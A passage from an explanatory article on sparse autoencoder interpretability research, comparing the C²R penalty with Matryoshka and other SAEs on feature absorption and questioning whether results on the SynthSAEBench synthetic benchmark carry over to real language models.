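where $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens with a strength of 1. The length of its list, $\lVert z_i\rVert_2$, is 10. If two latents each cover half of the tokens, their lengths are 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. The classic sparsity penalty is the same in both cases, but C²R discourages the split if the latents have similar directions.

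C²R can also discourage absorption. In the earlier four-feature experiment, a batch of 1,000 examples would contain the parent alone about 200 times and the parent with its child about 50 times. With complete absorption, the two latents' lengths add up to 24.1 and their directions have a similarity of 0.71, so the pair adds about 12.1 to the penalty before averaging. In the correct solution, the directions are perpendicular and the pair adds nothing.

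The similarity term matters here because the lengths alone would favour a small amount of absorption. In this example, the total length is lowest when the child latent has absorbed a third of the parent's direction. Jin and colleagues' proof uses only the lengths, so it applies only once absorption has passed a certain level. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of the pairs with absorption met this condition.

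They compared C²R with other methods on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents. One of these methods, OrtSAE, penalises latents that have similar directions. The table gives averages over five training runs. The last column shows how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, where 1 means no change.

| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Similarity to closest latent | Predictions preserved |
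|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

Jin and colleagues say that C²R consistently had the least absorption in this comparison, but their figures show that Matryoshka SAEs had about half as much as C²R on Gemma. The gap was smaller on Llama 3 8B, where the absorption rate was 0.035 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.041 for C²R. C²R did better on Qwen3 8B, where every method had a rate below 0.01. Increasing the C²R penalty reduced absorption on Gemma to 0.043, but the share of predictions preserved then fell to 0.952, lower than with Matryoshka SAEs.

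The evidence on splitting is weaker. All four methods used only slightly more than one latent per letter, and the confidence intervals for C²R and plain BatchTopK overlap. C²R's low similarity between latents is also unsurprising because its penalty directly encourages it.

C²R adds little training time and barely worsens reconstruction. But Matryoshka SAEs also worsened reconstruction only slightly by this measure, and they did best when researchers used latents to remove misleading correlations from a classifier, scoring 0.117 compared with 0.105 for C²R and 0.035 for BatchTopK alone. For a researcher mainly concerned about absorption, Matryoshka SAEs still seem the better choice on Gemma.

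### Whether gains on synthetic features carry over

The linear representation hypothesis holds in SynthSAEBench by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the errors to the SAEs and their training rather than to the hypothesis.

This conclusion is fair for the synthetic data, but the benchmark can't show whether the hypothesis is true of a real model, where both problems could occur together. Failure on the benchmark also doesn't guarantee failure elsewhere. Nobody knows how many features a language model has. If Gemma 2 2B has far fewer than a billion, their directions may overlap less than the synthetic ones do.

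Some evidence suggests that results on synthetic data carry over to real models. Matryoshka SAEs matched features best on the synthetic data and had the least absorption in most tests on real models, despite poorer reconstructions. Matching pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern in both settings. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already knew about these patterns when they published the benchmark, so reproducing them is a weaker test than predicting something new.

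The benchmark may also favour Matryoshka SAEs. About two-thirds of its features belong to hierarchies in which a parent is always at least as common as its children, and Matryoshka training favours general features like these parents. A hybrid recording can similarly favour a sorter that uses the same motion correction that was used to make the recording. The reduction in absorption on Gemma is therefore better evidence for Matryoshka SAEs than their synthetic scores, although it depends on first-letter labels.

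Claude's improvements are a harder test because they came after the benchmark. So far, they have not clearly carried over to language models. Chanin found that the refined encoder seemed to fail there at its original setting, and that any benefit at gentler settings was hard to distinguish from noise. Testing one change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing. Chanin suspects that Claude adapted the SAE too closely to one synthetic model and plans to test the changes on a varied set of synthetic models. That would reveal overfitting to particular frequencies or correlations, but if every model in the set has linear features, it would not reveal overfitting to that assumption.

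An SAE could score perfectly on separate synthetic features and still arbitrarily divide a continuous one, such as the curve for time of day. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to the benchmark but note that scoring them will be difficult.

Spike-sorting researchers can compare simulations with paired recordings, as SpikeForest did to reveal the difference in precision and recall. SAE researchers can make a similar comparison using labelled concepts. Allowing more latents to fire tends to raise recall and lower precision in both SynthSAEBench and real models, so the synthetic data match real models in at least one way. But such agreement cannot show that the features themselves are alike, because labels are only indirect evidence of features.
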